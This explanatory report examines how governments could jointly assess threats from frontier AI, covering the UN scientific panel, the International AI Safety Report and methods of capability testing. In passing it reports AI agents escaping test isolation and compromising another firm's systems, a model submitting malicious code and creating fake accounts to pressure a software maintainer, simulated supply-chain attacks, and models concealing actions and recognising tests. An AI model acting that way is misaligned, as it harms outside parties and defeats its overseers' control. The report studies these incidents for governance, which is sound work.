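# International threat assessment of frontier AI and its use in governance decisions

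## What an international threat assessment of frontier AI is

An international threat assessment of frontier AI is a judgement, made for many governments at once, of the harm that the most capable AI systems could cause. It covers who or what would cause the harm, how they would cause it, how likely it is and how severe it would be. Governments have long assessed threats from armies, terrorist groups and epidemics, mostly separately. As of December 2026, no international organisation produces a complete threat assessment for AI, though several do parts of the work.

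"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents that people build on them. A general-purpose model can write code, analyse documents and help plan experiments, whereas a narrow system does one kind of task, such as filtering spam or planning a route. An agent takes actions over many steps, using tools and adjusting to the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) points out that the frontier is hard to define because a system can excel at one task and fail at another that looks no harder. Lawmakers have tended to use computing power as a stand-in for capability. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reports that South Korean and Chinese rules both set thresholds near 10²⁶ floating-point operations,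 the number of calculations used to train a model. Such a threshold is fairly easy to apply but becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computing. Some very capable models are also open-weight, which means that anyone can download their parameters, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. The developer cannot withdraw access to a model once it has been downloaded.

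"Threat assessment" is a term from security work. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) uses it for identifying and evaluating the people, actions or occurrences that could harm life, information, operations or property. It distinguishes this from a vulnerability assessment, which looks for a target's weak points, and from a risk assessment, which assigns values to risks so that officials can set priorities. A government making a decision about an AI model needs all three, so a threat assessment of frontier AI is best understood broadly, as a reasoned judgement that runs from the source of the danger to the likelihood and severity of the harm. The assessing body is the international organisation, panel or network that makes the assessment.

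### What it is easily confused with

An international threat assessment most closely resembles a synthesis of published science, such as the *International AI Safety Report* or the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University explains in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) that the Panel's remit is to analyse existing research, without doing its own, and to stay neutral on which policies governments should adopt. That probably helps states with very different views to accept what it writes. It also limits the Panel to what researchers have been able to publish, which is little on the gravest dangers. According to the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by ASIS, an association of security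 professionals, researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish the results, may break national security laws or weapons treaties, and data on how states use AI is often classified. When the United Nations (2026) released the Panel's preliminary report in July, it also noted that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but solid proof of a danger may arrive only after the chance to prevent it has gone. A threat assessment has to reach a judgement despite these gaps and state the level of confidence in it.

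A capability evaluation is much narrower than a threat assessment. It tests what one model can do, such as finding software flaws or guiding laboratory work. Companies already use these tests in safety decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published safety policies. The policies METR first studied in 2024 all used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which extra safeguards or decisions become necessary. But a test score does not measure danger in the world. The Federation of American Scientists notes that answering virology questions well does not necessarily show that a model can help anyone carry out harmful biological work. A score can also understate the danger, because a model that scores low on its own can become dangerous once a motivated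 user connects it to tools. Uplift is closer to what an assessor wants to measure. It is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when an AI model helps, compared with the other tools that person could use. Even a good measurement of uplift does not show whether anybody intends the harm or whether existing defences would stop it.

A national intelligence estimate also judges intent and likelihood, drawing on secret sources, but unlike an international assessment, it is written by one country's agencies for that country's leaders. Other governments usually cannot inspect the evidence and may suspect the motive. The closest thing to a shared estimate so far is a joint warning issued on 22 June 2026 by the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the "Five Eyes" intelligence allies. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance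 warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) reported their view that frontier AI was about to strengthen offensive hacking greatly and that the threat called for urgent action. The warning was a joint judgement, but it came from five governments that have shared intelligence for decades, and it covered only one kind of harm.

### The chain from actor to harm

Any claim that frontier AI threatens something can be set out as a sequence of five parts: an actor or an AI system, a capability, a vulnerability, an event, and a harm. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2012 for federal computer systems, uses nearly the same parts. In an outline of that model on the website of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, a threat source with some capability and intent starts an event, the event exploits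 vulnerabilities, and an adverse impact follows.

Each link needs its own evidence, and an argument can have strong evidence for one and none for the next. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* points to this gap in the debate on extinction, where many prominent people are concerned but there are very few step-by-step accounts of how a system could get from its present abilities to a catastrophe.

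Analysts sometimes turn the chain into arithmetic. For a deliberate attack, DHS treats the threat as the likelihood that an adversary attempts it, and the vulnerability as the likelihood that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying the two by the damage gives

expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × harm if it succeeds.

As a made-up example, suppose the chance of an attempted attack in a given year is 10% and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 20%. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then 2%. If a new model doubles both, because more people dare to try and a larger share of them succeed, the yearly chance becomes 20% × 40%, or 8%. That is four times as high, without counting any increase in the damage an attack would do. AI can affect several of these factors at once, which is one reason why testing a single ability gives a government only limited information about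 the overall risk.

The Federation of American Scientists rightly warns against taking the formula literally. Its terms are not independent, because attackers adapt. The DHS lexicon calls this threat shifting and gives the example of an adversary who responds to barriers around one of several neighbouring government buildings by picking an unprotected one. An assessor who lowers the estimate for the defended building but leaves its neighbours' estimates unchanged will get the total wrong. The formula is useful for showing which assumption drives a result, but it is a poor way to calculate that result.

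In a cyberattack on infrastructure, the actor is a criminal group or a state, the capability is a model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the vulnerability is an unrepaired flaw at an electricity company, for example. Staff who can be fooled by a convincing message are also a vulnerability. The event is the intrusion, and the harm is the blackout and its consequences. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) places AI's effect in the early stages of an attack, from scouting a target to developing the exploit, where it reduces the time, cost and expertise an attacker needs. The evidence is strongest at the start of this chain. According to ASIS, the *International AI Safety Report* found that criminals and state-sponsored attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It is much harder to say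 how much this raises the chance of a long blackout. A catastrophic vulnerability is a weakness whose exploitation could cause harm on a very large scale, whether it lies in the systems society relies on or in an AI system's own safeguards.

The links that are hardest to assess are different for a biological weapon. The actor has the intent but lacks the skill, and the capability is the uplift a model would provide. The vulnerabilities are gaps in the model's safeguards, in controls on materials and in public health defences. The event would be a release, and the harm would be an outbreak. Nearly all the AI-specific evidence comes from tests of the capability link, so assessors must infer the rest from past attackers and epidemics.

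Loss of control over an AI agent does not require a malicious person. The chain starts with the system itself. Its capability is to pursue a task through many steps and get round obstacles, the vulnerability is a weakness in the barriers or monitoring around it, and the event is that it acts outside the limits its operators set. The harm could range from damaged computers to something far worse. Here the line between threat and vulnerability blurs, because weak oversight can turn a tool into a threat. Milder forms have already occurred. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's own models got past controls meant to isolate them during internal tests and compromised the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. A critical incident is an event in which an AI system causes severe harm or a serious loss of control, or comes close to doing so. A near miss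 is an event that could have caused severe harm but did not.

### Why governments might want a joint assessment, and why they might refuse

The main argument for assessing threats jointly is that harm from AI crosses borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, observed that people can reach AI products from abroad and that misuse and accidents have effects abroad, so national regulation may fail to manage the risk even within the nation that adopts it. A government can ban a dangerous model and still suffer an attack by someone using it in another country. People in most of the world also use the same models, with the same weaknesses in their safeguards, so dozens of governments looking for those weaknesses separately would mostly repeat one another's work.

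Governments would not start from equal positions. According to The Next Web (2026), the UN Panel put the United States' share of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers at about three-quarters and China's at roughly 15%. Companies based in those two countries build most frontier models. Every other government depends heavily on what foreign companies and the two rival powers choose to tell it, so a joint assessment is a way for it to learn more. The United States and China need an assessment less for that purpose. If they want one, it will more likely be because it gives each some influence over what the other does.

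The GCSP piece is optimistic that the major powers want an international threat assessment. It finds them converging on four worries: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It cites a May 2026 statement by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists. This seems to be evidence only of a shared agenda. Two governments can share all four worries and still disagree completely about how likely each one is, which is what a threat assessment is meant to establish.

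The main argument against an international assessment is that states guard their secrets and their freedom to decide. Governments never hand over some of the best evidence. Telling others that a rival's hackers use a certain model can expose the source who reported it, and a state may keep quiet about a flaw in a widely used system because it hopes to exploit it. Even the GCSP piece expects governments to classify some evaluations. An authoritative joint finding also makes it awkward for a government to carry on as if nothing were wrong, and governments know this before they sign up. The US executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to frontier models before release, and explicitly rejects mandatory licensing. An administration that will not require its own companies to hold a licence is unlikely to let an international panel's finding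 bind them. Ho and colleagues add that the advantages of leading in AI discourage states from regulating it adequately, and that any expert commission would have to resist attempts to politicise its work.

This objection is serious, especially for pooling raw intelligence and issuing binding findings. It carries fairly little weight against common test methods or an agreed account of an incident that is already public. The Five Eyes warning shows that intelligence partners can publish a shared conclusion without publishing the underlying evidence. No one has yet shown that governments that distrust each other could do the same for frontier AI.

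### The steps from mandate to decision

Governments begin with a mandate, in which they state what they want assessed and why, and choose a body to do it. That body arranges tests of the models, usually through AI safety institutes, which are government bodies, with varying official names, that test advanced AI and study its risks. It also gathers reports of critical incidents and near misses, and examines catastrophic vulnerabilities under rules that keep the details from spreading. It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, states how confident it is, and reports to governments. Triggers are rules that link a finding to a response, such as a meeting, an alert or a restriction, and they work best if governments have agreed on them beforehand. The last step is a decision. It could be to adopt cross-border licensing, in which permission to develop, sell or use a model in several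 countries depends on shared requirements. A variant is jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies a state's regulation of AI and leaves individual companies and models to that state. The decision could also be to make a treaty, which needs verification, meaning checks that other states can trust that a state or company is doing what it agreed to do.

A threat assessment has to be repeated. NIST divides an assessment into preparing, conducting, communicating and maintaining it, and warns that the validity of any assessment is "bounded in time". For frontier AI, that time is short. The Five Eyes agencies said that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). A panel that reports once a year could be describing models that most users have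 already replaced. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise calls for regular reassessment, and for governments to exchange risk information across borders.

International bodies already do some of the early steps. The UN Panel has a mandate for synthesis. On testing, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a ten-member network of institutes that completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The network gives them a common method, but not an international power to test a model if its developer or home government objects. Incident reporting is more fragmented. California and New York have reporting laws, and China's frameworks call for rapid reports of serious incidents,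 but no worldwide body is entitled to receive such reports.

No international body carries out the remaining steps. None assesses catastrophic vulnerabilities in confidence for governments generally, and none regularly estimates how likely and how severe the harms are. The UN has surveyed opinion on global risks, and IISD, a sustainable development institute, reports that over 1,100 respondents in 136 countries placed harm from AI among the risks that are very important and that multilateral institutions are least prepared for. The survey measured concern rather than likelihood. No agreed trigger obliges governments to respond to an international finding about a frontier model, no cross-border licence exists for such models, and no treaty provides for verifying limits on their development. In *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, Microsoft was still urging governments to align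 their testing and prepare for severe incidents that cross borders. Microsoft has a commercial interest in facing one set of tests instead of many, but its account of the state of preparation matches the rest of the evidence.

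## Choosing who assesses and what they cover

Governments that set up an assessing body have to decide how much it covers, who has final say over the text, what evidence it may use and how often it reports. These choices involve trade-offs, because a body that every government trusts tends to be slow, and one that works fast usually does so by keeping most governments out of the drafting. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that no single institution could meet all the competing demands. They drew on a July 2024 workshop run by Oxford University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

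### Scope, control, sources and rhythm

A narrow mandate covers only the dangers of the most advanced models, which a small group of specialists can study in depth and write up quickly. But many governments worry more about falling behind in AI than about catastrophes, and Pouget and colleagues put China and France among the countries that a risks-only report might frustrate. Later evidence supports them. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before its first conference on AI governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A wide mandate therefore attracts governments, but it also gives them more to disagree about, and the findings on dangerous models compete for attention with findings on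 farming and schools. The narrow mandate is better for a threat assessment, though its sponsors should expect many governments to treat the result as somebody else's concern.

Scientists who control the text can finish sooner and report findings that governments would rather not read. But governments find it harder to disown an assessment if their own diplomats agreed the wording. Pouget and colleagues warn that political interests are a particular danger where the evidence is very uncertain, as when a panel assigns likelihoods to future scenarios. This is a problem for threat assessments, because much of what they add to a review of the science is a judgement of likelihood.

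If a body uses only published sources, anyone can check its work. But companies hold the newest facts about frontier models, and even the published research often appears without peer review because the field moves so fast. Confidential evidence would make an assessment more current, but readers would have to take it on trust, and companies would still choose what to hand over. Pouget and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that collects company data and filters, aggregates and anonymises the sensitive parts before publication. This would work well for trends but badly for a government deciding about one particular model, because anonymising the data can remove the name the government needs.

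A yearly report is quick by the standards of international science but slow for AI. One way to speed things up is to publish in stages. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed that four working groups report on their own topics, update those reports six months later and issue extra ones when something urgent came up. A committee of experts would then combine the material into an annual volume. However, Oweke notes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the short briefs the UN's new AI panel may issue between annual reports receive less scientific scrutiny than the reports themselves.

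### How older scientific panels agree their text

The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists write a long report from peer-reviewed research, and representatives of 195 governments then approve a summary for policymakers line by line. Their approval makes it easy to build the findings into national policy and international agreements. Pouget and colleagues say a full round takes five to seven years. They also report that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic in pursuit of political compromise.

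The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is a looser version of the IPCC. Governments help set the scope of an assessment at the start and approve the summary at the end, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. Its authors may use government reports, publications by non-profit groups, and indigenous and local knowledge. Oweke says its cycle lasts three years. Pouget and colleagues say this flexibility has made its work somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy, and they cite a call in a 2019 review for IPBES to do more to inform policy.

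At the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), governments supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the text. The General Assembly, which includes all UN members, gives the reports some political weight by passing resolutions that acknowledge them. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this arrangement would work for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee does not cover economic benefits or safety standards, and it has only 31 member countries.

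Their doubt about legitimacy is reasonable, but an IPCC timetable would be too slow for a threat assessment, because developers would replace the assessed models many times in five years. To keep some government control without the delay, Morse and colleagues proposed a council of 40 elected states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to government or industry. The experts' draft would be the default text. Any state on the council could dissent in a footnote, but changing the wording would take a two-thirds majority.

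If all 40 states vote, a two-thirds majority is 27, so no single government could hold anything up by objecting. That is an improvement on line-by-line consensus. However, the council would also need a two-thirds majority to approve the finished report, so 14 states acting together could block its publication. They could use that threat to bargain over wording they lack the votes to amend.

### Dividing the work between the UN and states

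Someone also has to gather the data, and they need not be the people who analyse it. Just after the UN agreed to create its AI panel, Fournier-Tombs described in The Global Observatory four arrangements that the UN already uses for other dangers.

In the arrangement she associates with the IPCC, the UN both collects and analyses data for the world as a whole. This gives uniform methods and results that readers can compare from year to year, but it can miss conditions particular to one country. For food insecurity, the UN instead uses the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification to assess vulnerable countries one at a time on a five-level scale, and a country that crosses a set level can become eligible for intervention. Assessing countries individually is more useful to the country concerned but takes far more money and coordination.

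The UN can also leave most of the work to governments. For epidemics, aviation safety and nuclear risk, national bodies assess their own countries within a common framework and report to the World Health Organization, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which compile the results. Governments know their own circumstances and feel some ownership of the findings, but the quality varies and reports arrive late or incomplete. In the remaining option, an international body gathers the data and national bodies draw the conclusions. The World Bank's Climate Change Knowledge Portal is her example.

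Fournier-Tombs expected the AI panel to begin with its own global assessment, which it did, and perhaps add national ones later with help from existing OECD and UNESCO observatories. Her scheme has a gap for frontier AI because the data in each arrangement come from the UN or from states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. If states assessed themselves, most would have nothing to report about frontier models, and the few that did would depend on their own companies for data.

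### The argument for two reports

In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed a single intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI to build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and how to manage them. A year later, Pouget and colleagues argued for splitting the work. They wanted the UN to produce a broad report over several years, covering both benefits and risks, with governments deeply involved, as they are in the IPCC. They accepted that the process would be slow and somewhat political because its purpose was to build support among governments.

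A separate body would report at least once a year, only on the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. The UN report could draw on the separate body's technical depth, and UN recognition would give that body more influence. The two should stay loosely connected, such as through shared advisers or joint events, so that a dispute in one did not delay the other.

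The annual report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates on competence (resources, contacts and expertise), independence (freedom from capture by any one government, company or viewpoint) and robustness (the ability to keep working through disputes among members or funders).

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
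| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes had technical staff and close contact with developers, but they were young, and their network had fewer members than the group of countries behind the first safety report. The OECD had long experience with yearly technical reports, but it decides by consensus among its 38 mostly wealthy member countries, which do not include China. The International Science Council brings together scientific organisations from around the world and is independent of governments, but it depends on project-by-project funding and might have little leverage over companies. Pouget and colleagues offered these ratings only as first indications. They added that if the world could manage just one process, a scientific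 report led by the UN would probably be the most viable.

### The International AI Safety Report

The narrower of the two existing assessments began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There the British government, supported by 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a report on the state of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has chaired it from the start. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

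Britain alone set the procedures for the interim version and gave the chair full editorial control. An advisory panel of government nominees could comment and register dissent, and Ireland's representative objected that the tone was too negative. The writers used published sources and had no way to receive classified or proprietary data. This arrangement is close to the UNSCEAR model but lacks the General Assembly's backing.

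The second International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More than 100 experts contributed. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, and that the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The advisers gave only technical feedback. The report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and the available safeguards, and does not endorse any particular policy.

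A year between editions proved too long, so Bengio's team published two shorter "key updates", one in October 2025 on capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on safeguards and risk management. Because scientists were in charge, the team could publish these without asking dozens of governments to approve the text.

However, its political support has weakened. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second, released in 2026. China was among the countries that nominated an adviser for the second edition.

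### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's panel has a much broader remit. Minkara (2026) traces the panel to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which had spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion. The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution created the panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the panel's findings.

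The resolution gives the 40 experts a three-year term and allows no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Each year the experts are to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, along with any thematic briefs they think necessary. Military AI is outside the mandate.

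Governments have no power to approve the Panel's reports. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, recounts that the bloc wanted a modest way to give administrative guidance and more say over nominations, while richer countries fiercely opposed any means of government influence. The negotiators also failed to agree on detailed principles for how the Panel should work. The Panel had to write its own rules of procedure, whereas at the IPCC and IPBES a meeting of all member states sets them.

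The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had very little time to prepare its preliminary report. Its members first met in March 2026 and released the report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to security, human rights and child safety. The Panel says it expresses "a broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point. When the co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, presented the report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, they declined to recommend policies. Tanner and colleagues write that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the Panel's role as a source of evidence.

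The Panel's independence from industry and donors is less secure than its independence from governments. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The resolution directs the UN to support the Panel within existing resources and encourages voluntary contributions, which must be public. The preliminary report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. None of this shows that anyone altered a finding. But the Panel cannot compel companies to disclose anything, so it depends heavily on its reputation, and steadier public funding would be a cheap way to protect that reputation.

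The United Nations expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The second Global Dialogue will meet in New York that May, and the General Assembly may decide during a wider review of its digital policy whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. The Panel's members serve until February 2029.

### Why the United States objected

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members on 12 February 2026, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 117 countries voted in favour, including Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia.

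The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, argued that the UN had gone far beyond its remit and expertise in creating the Panel, Newsday reported. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American side also urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian work rather than try to regulate or stifle a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition.

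Other governments responded mainly by stressing the need for cooperation. Spain, which had led the negotiations together with Costa Rica, said that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc and China, regretted the vote and repeated the demand that poorer countries have a fair part in shaping the rules. Secretary-General António Guterres said the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, whom three UN bodies had reviewed.

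The Panel can neither regulate nor recommend, and the resolution gives its findings no legal force, so the complaint about authority is weak as an objection to the Panel itself. It makes more sense as a worry about where the process leads, since the Panel reports to a forum where governments discuss AI governance, and the chairs of the next Dialogue must seek common understandings on priorities. On authoritarian influence, the nationality limit leaves China with two of the 40 members, the same number as the United States, and Russia has one. Ukraine abstained because it considered the Russian member's links to Russian state institutions a possible conflict of interest.

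The point about transparency is harder to dismiss. The resolution required an open call with published criteria, but the Secretary-General then proposed a single list of members, which the Assembly voted on as a whole. Britain voted in favour but asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. This was good advice, because a government that dislikes a finding can attack an unexplained procedure instead of disputing the evidence.

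A better procedure probably would not have won American support. In the same month, the United States also withheld its backing from the International AI Safety Report, which is outside the UN and follows a mandate that American allies helped create. The administration seems to object to international judgements about AI more generally. It has not withdrawn entirely, since it sent an official to speak in Geneva.

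### What governments built instead

Pouget and colleagues wanted two reports, one broad and one narrow, and both now nominally exist. But the UN Panel is nearly the opposite of what they proposed. They asked for a slow process in which governments help write the text, and warned that a scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the material on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings.

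They have been wrong about speed so far. They expected a UN report to take too long, but the Panel published within four months of its first meeting because governments did not have to approve the text. The worry about dilution looks better founded, since security and loss of control take up a modest part of the preliminary report, which also has to cover education, agriculture and minority languages. The evidence on legitimacy is mixed. The 117 votes show broad support for the Panel's membership, but they do not commit governments to its conclusions as approving an IPCC summary would.

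The narrow report never got the permanent international home that Pouget and colleagues thought it needed. Britain's AI Security Institute still supplied much of the secretariat for the 2026 edition, alongside Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The two assessments are also more closely linked than the plan intended. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the Panel's preliminary report cites the 2026 safety report. These links probably prevent needless contradictions, but they also make agreement between the assessments weaker evidence than it looks, because the Panel's report partly repeats the safety report.

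### What the two mandates leave out

Both bodies can tell governments what the public research supports. A threat assessment also needs several things that neither can easily provide, and the first is confidential evidence. The Panel has no right to see a company's internal tests or an intelligence agency's files. It may consult outside experts informally, so someone could brief its members in private, but an assessment of existing research can hardly rely on private briefings. The safety report likewise depends on what researchers and companies publish.

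The exclusion of military AI leaves state weapons programmes out of the assessment, although states are among the actors best able to carry out an attack. In its preliminary report, the Panel interprets the exclusion as covering the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military domain. It can therefore consider a terrorist's use of a chatbot, but not a state weapons programme's use of the same model. Governments agreed to the exclusion because they would never have let a UN panel examine their armed forces, and they seem unlikely to change their minds.

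Named models and quick warnings are less clear-cut, because the Panel has already gone beyond its yearly report. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face to July 2026. On 21 September the Panel released its first brief, which was about the incident. According to the UN's summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel concluded that basic security practices had failed and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The Panel named the companies and judged what went wrong, so its mandate evidently allows both.

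But OpenAI had already made this case public. If a developer or a government had kept a similar event quiet, the Panel would have had nothing to analyse, and no rule requires anyone to report such events to it. The brief also took about two months, which is remarkably fast for a UN body and was possible only because the Panel released an unedited version. Even so, it would have come late as a warning to other companies running similar tests.

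The mandates also don't require anyone to estimate how likely a harm is. The brief explains how the same mechanisms could lead to worse outcomes in more capable agents, but explicitly does not predict a severe loss of control. The preliminary report finds that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to engineer a pandemic, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. These statements are scientifically honest, but a minister deciding whether to restrict a model would still have to ask someone for a best guess at how likely the harm is.

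The General Assembly could widen the Panel's terms in 2027, and a duty to publish a brief within weeks of a major incident would be a sensible addition. Giving the Panel confidential information would be a mistake, because its value comes from having members from every region, including rival states, who can support each finding with evidence that anyone can read. Developers and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to share secrets with such a group, and governments outside the arrangement would have reason to distrust conclusions based on evidence they could not see. Confidential work more likely belongs with a smaller body that has strict access rules and accepts that fewer states will trust it. The Panel would then review whatever that body can publish.

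## Testing what the models can do

Whichever body makes the assessment, most of its evidence about the models themselves will come from capability evaluations. These can show fairly quickly that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much worse at showing that it lacks one. Ruling out an ability is also getting harder as models learn to recognise tests.

### How testers run an evaluation

Testers begin by choosing a harmful task. They take a route to harm, such as a criminal breaking into an electricity company, and look for the steps where a model would help most. They must narrow a broad worry such as "it helps hackers" to a task with a clear end point, such as taking control of a particular server. Otherwise two testers could watch the same run and disagree about whether the model succeeded.

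Testers cannot let a model attack a real electricity company, so they build a stand-in. For hacking, this may be a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, or a cyber range, which imitates an organisation's whole network. For biology, it is often a set of written questions about laboratory work or a practical task with a harmless organism. A stand-in always leaves something out, and a simulated company may, for example, have no security staff.

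A simulated test environment must also contain the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) learned this when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access deliberately switched on, its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) identified in July, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm and has since tightened its security.

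AISI used a safer design to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the entire environment, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real computer. GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The simulated environment is probably less convincing than a network of real machines, so this design gives up some realism for safety.

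Next, testers give the model tools and time. A determined attacker would let it run code, keep notes and try again after a mistake, so testers should do the same. Time limits matter as much. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardest cyber range lasted 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures.

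To measure uplift, testers also need people who attempt the task without the model. The cleanest method is to divide volunteers at random into two groups, give both groups internet access, and give only one the model. Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed with the model and 4 of 50 succeed without it. The success rates are 20% and 8%, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 1 to plus 25 percentage points, so testers cannot rule out that the model made no difference. Larger trials take longer, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results are ready. Testers therefore often compare a model's score with experts' scores instead. This is cheaper, but a model that beats biologists on a written test may still be of little help to a beginner in the lab.

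The last step is to report the uncertainty, which is easy to get wrong when nothing bad happens. Suppose testers try 300 times to make a model do something harmful and it never does. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. When no trial fails, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. Lowering the limit to ten failures in a million uses would therefore take about 300,000 trials without a failure. This calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, but an attacker will search for requests that work. It also limits only the estimated failure rate, not the probability of harm.

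Testers need far fewer runs to show that a model has an ability than to rule one out. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the same range in all 12 runs. By the same method, its true success rate there is probably at least 78%. Those 12 runs were enough to show that the model could do the job, whereas 300 trials without a failure could still easily miss rare failures.

### What testers need from developers and governments

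Testers need access to a model before release, when a bad result can still change what the developer does. AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. Four days is a short testing period when a typical successful run takes most of a day. AISI published its results on 1 December, some time after the public gained access to the model.

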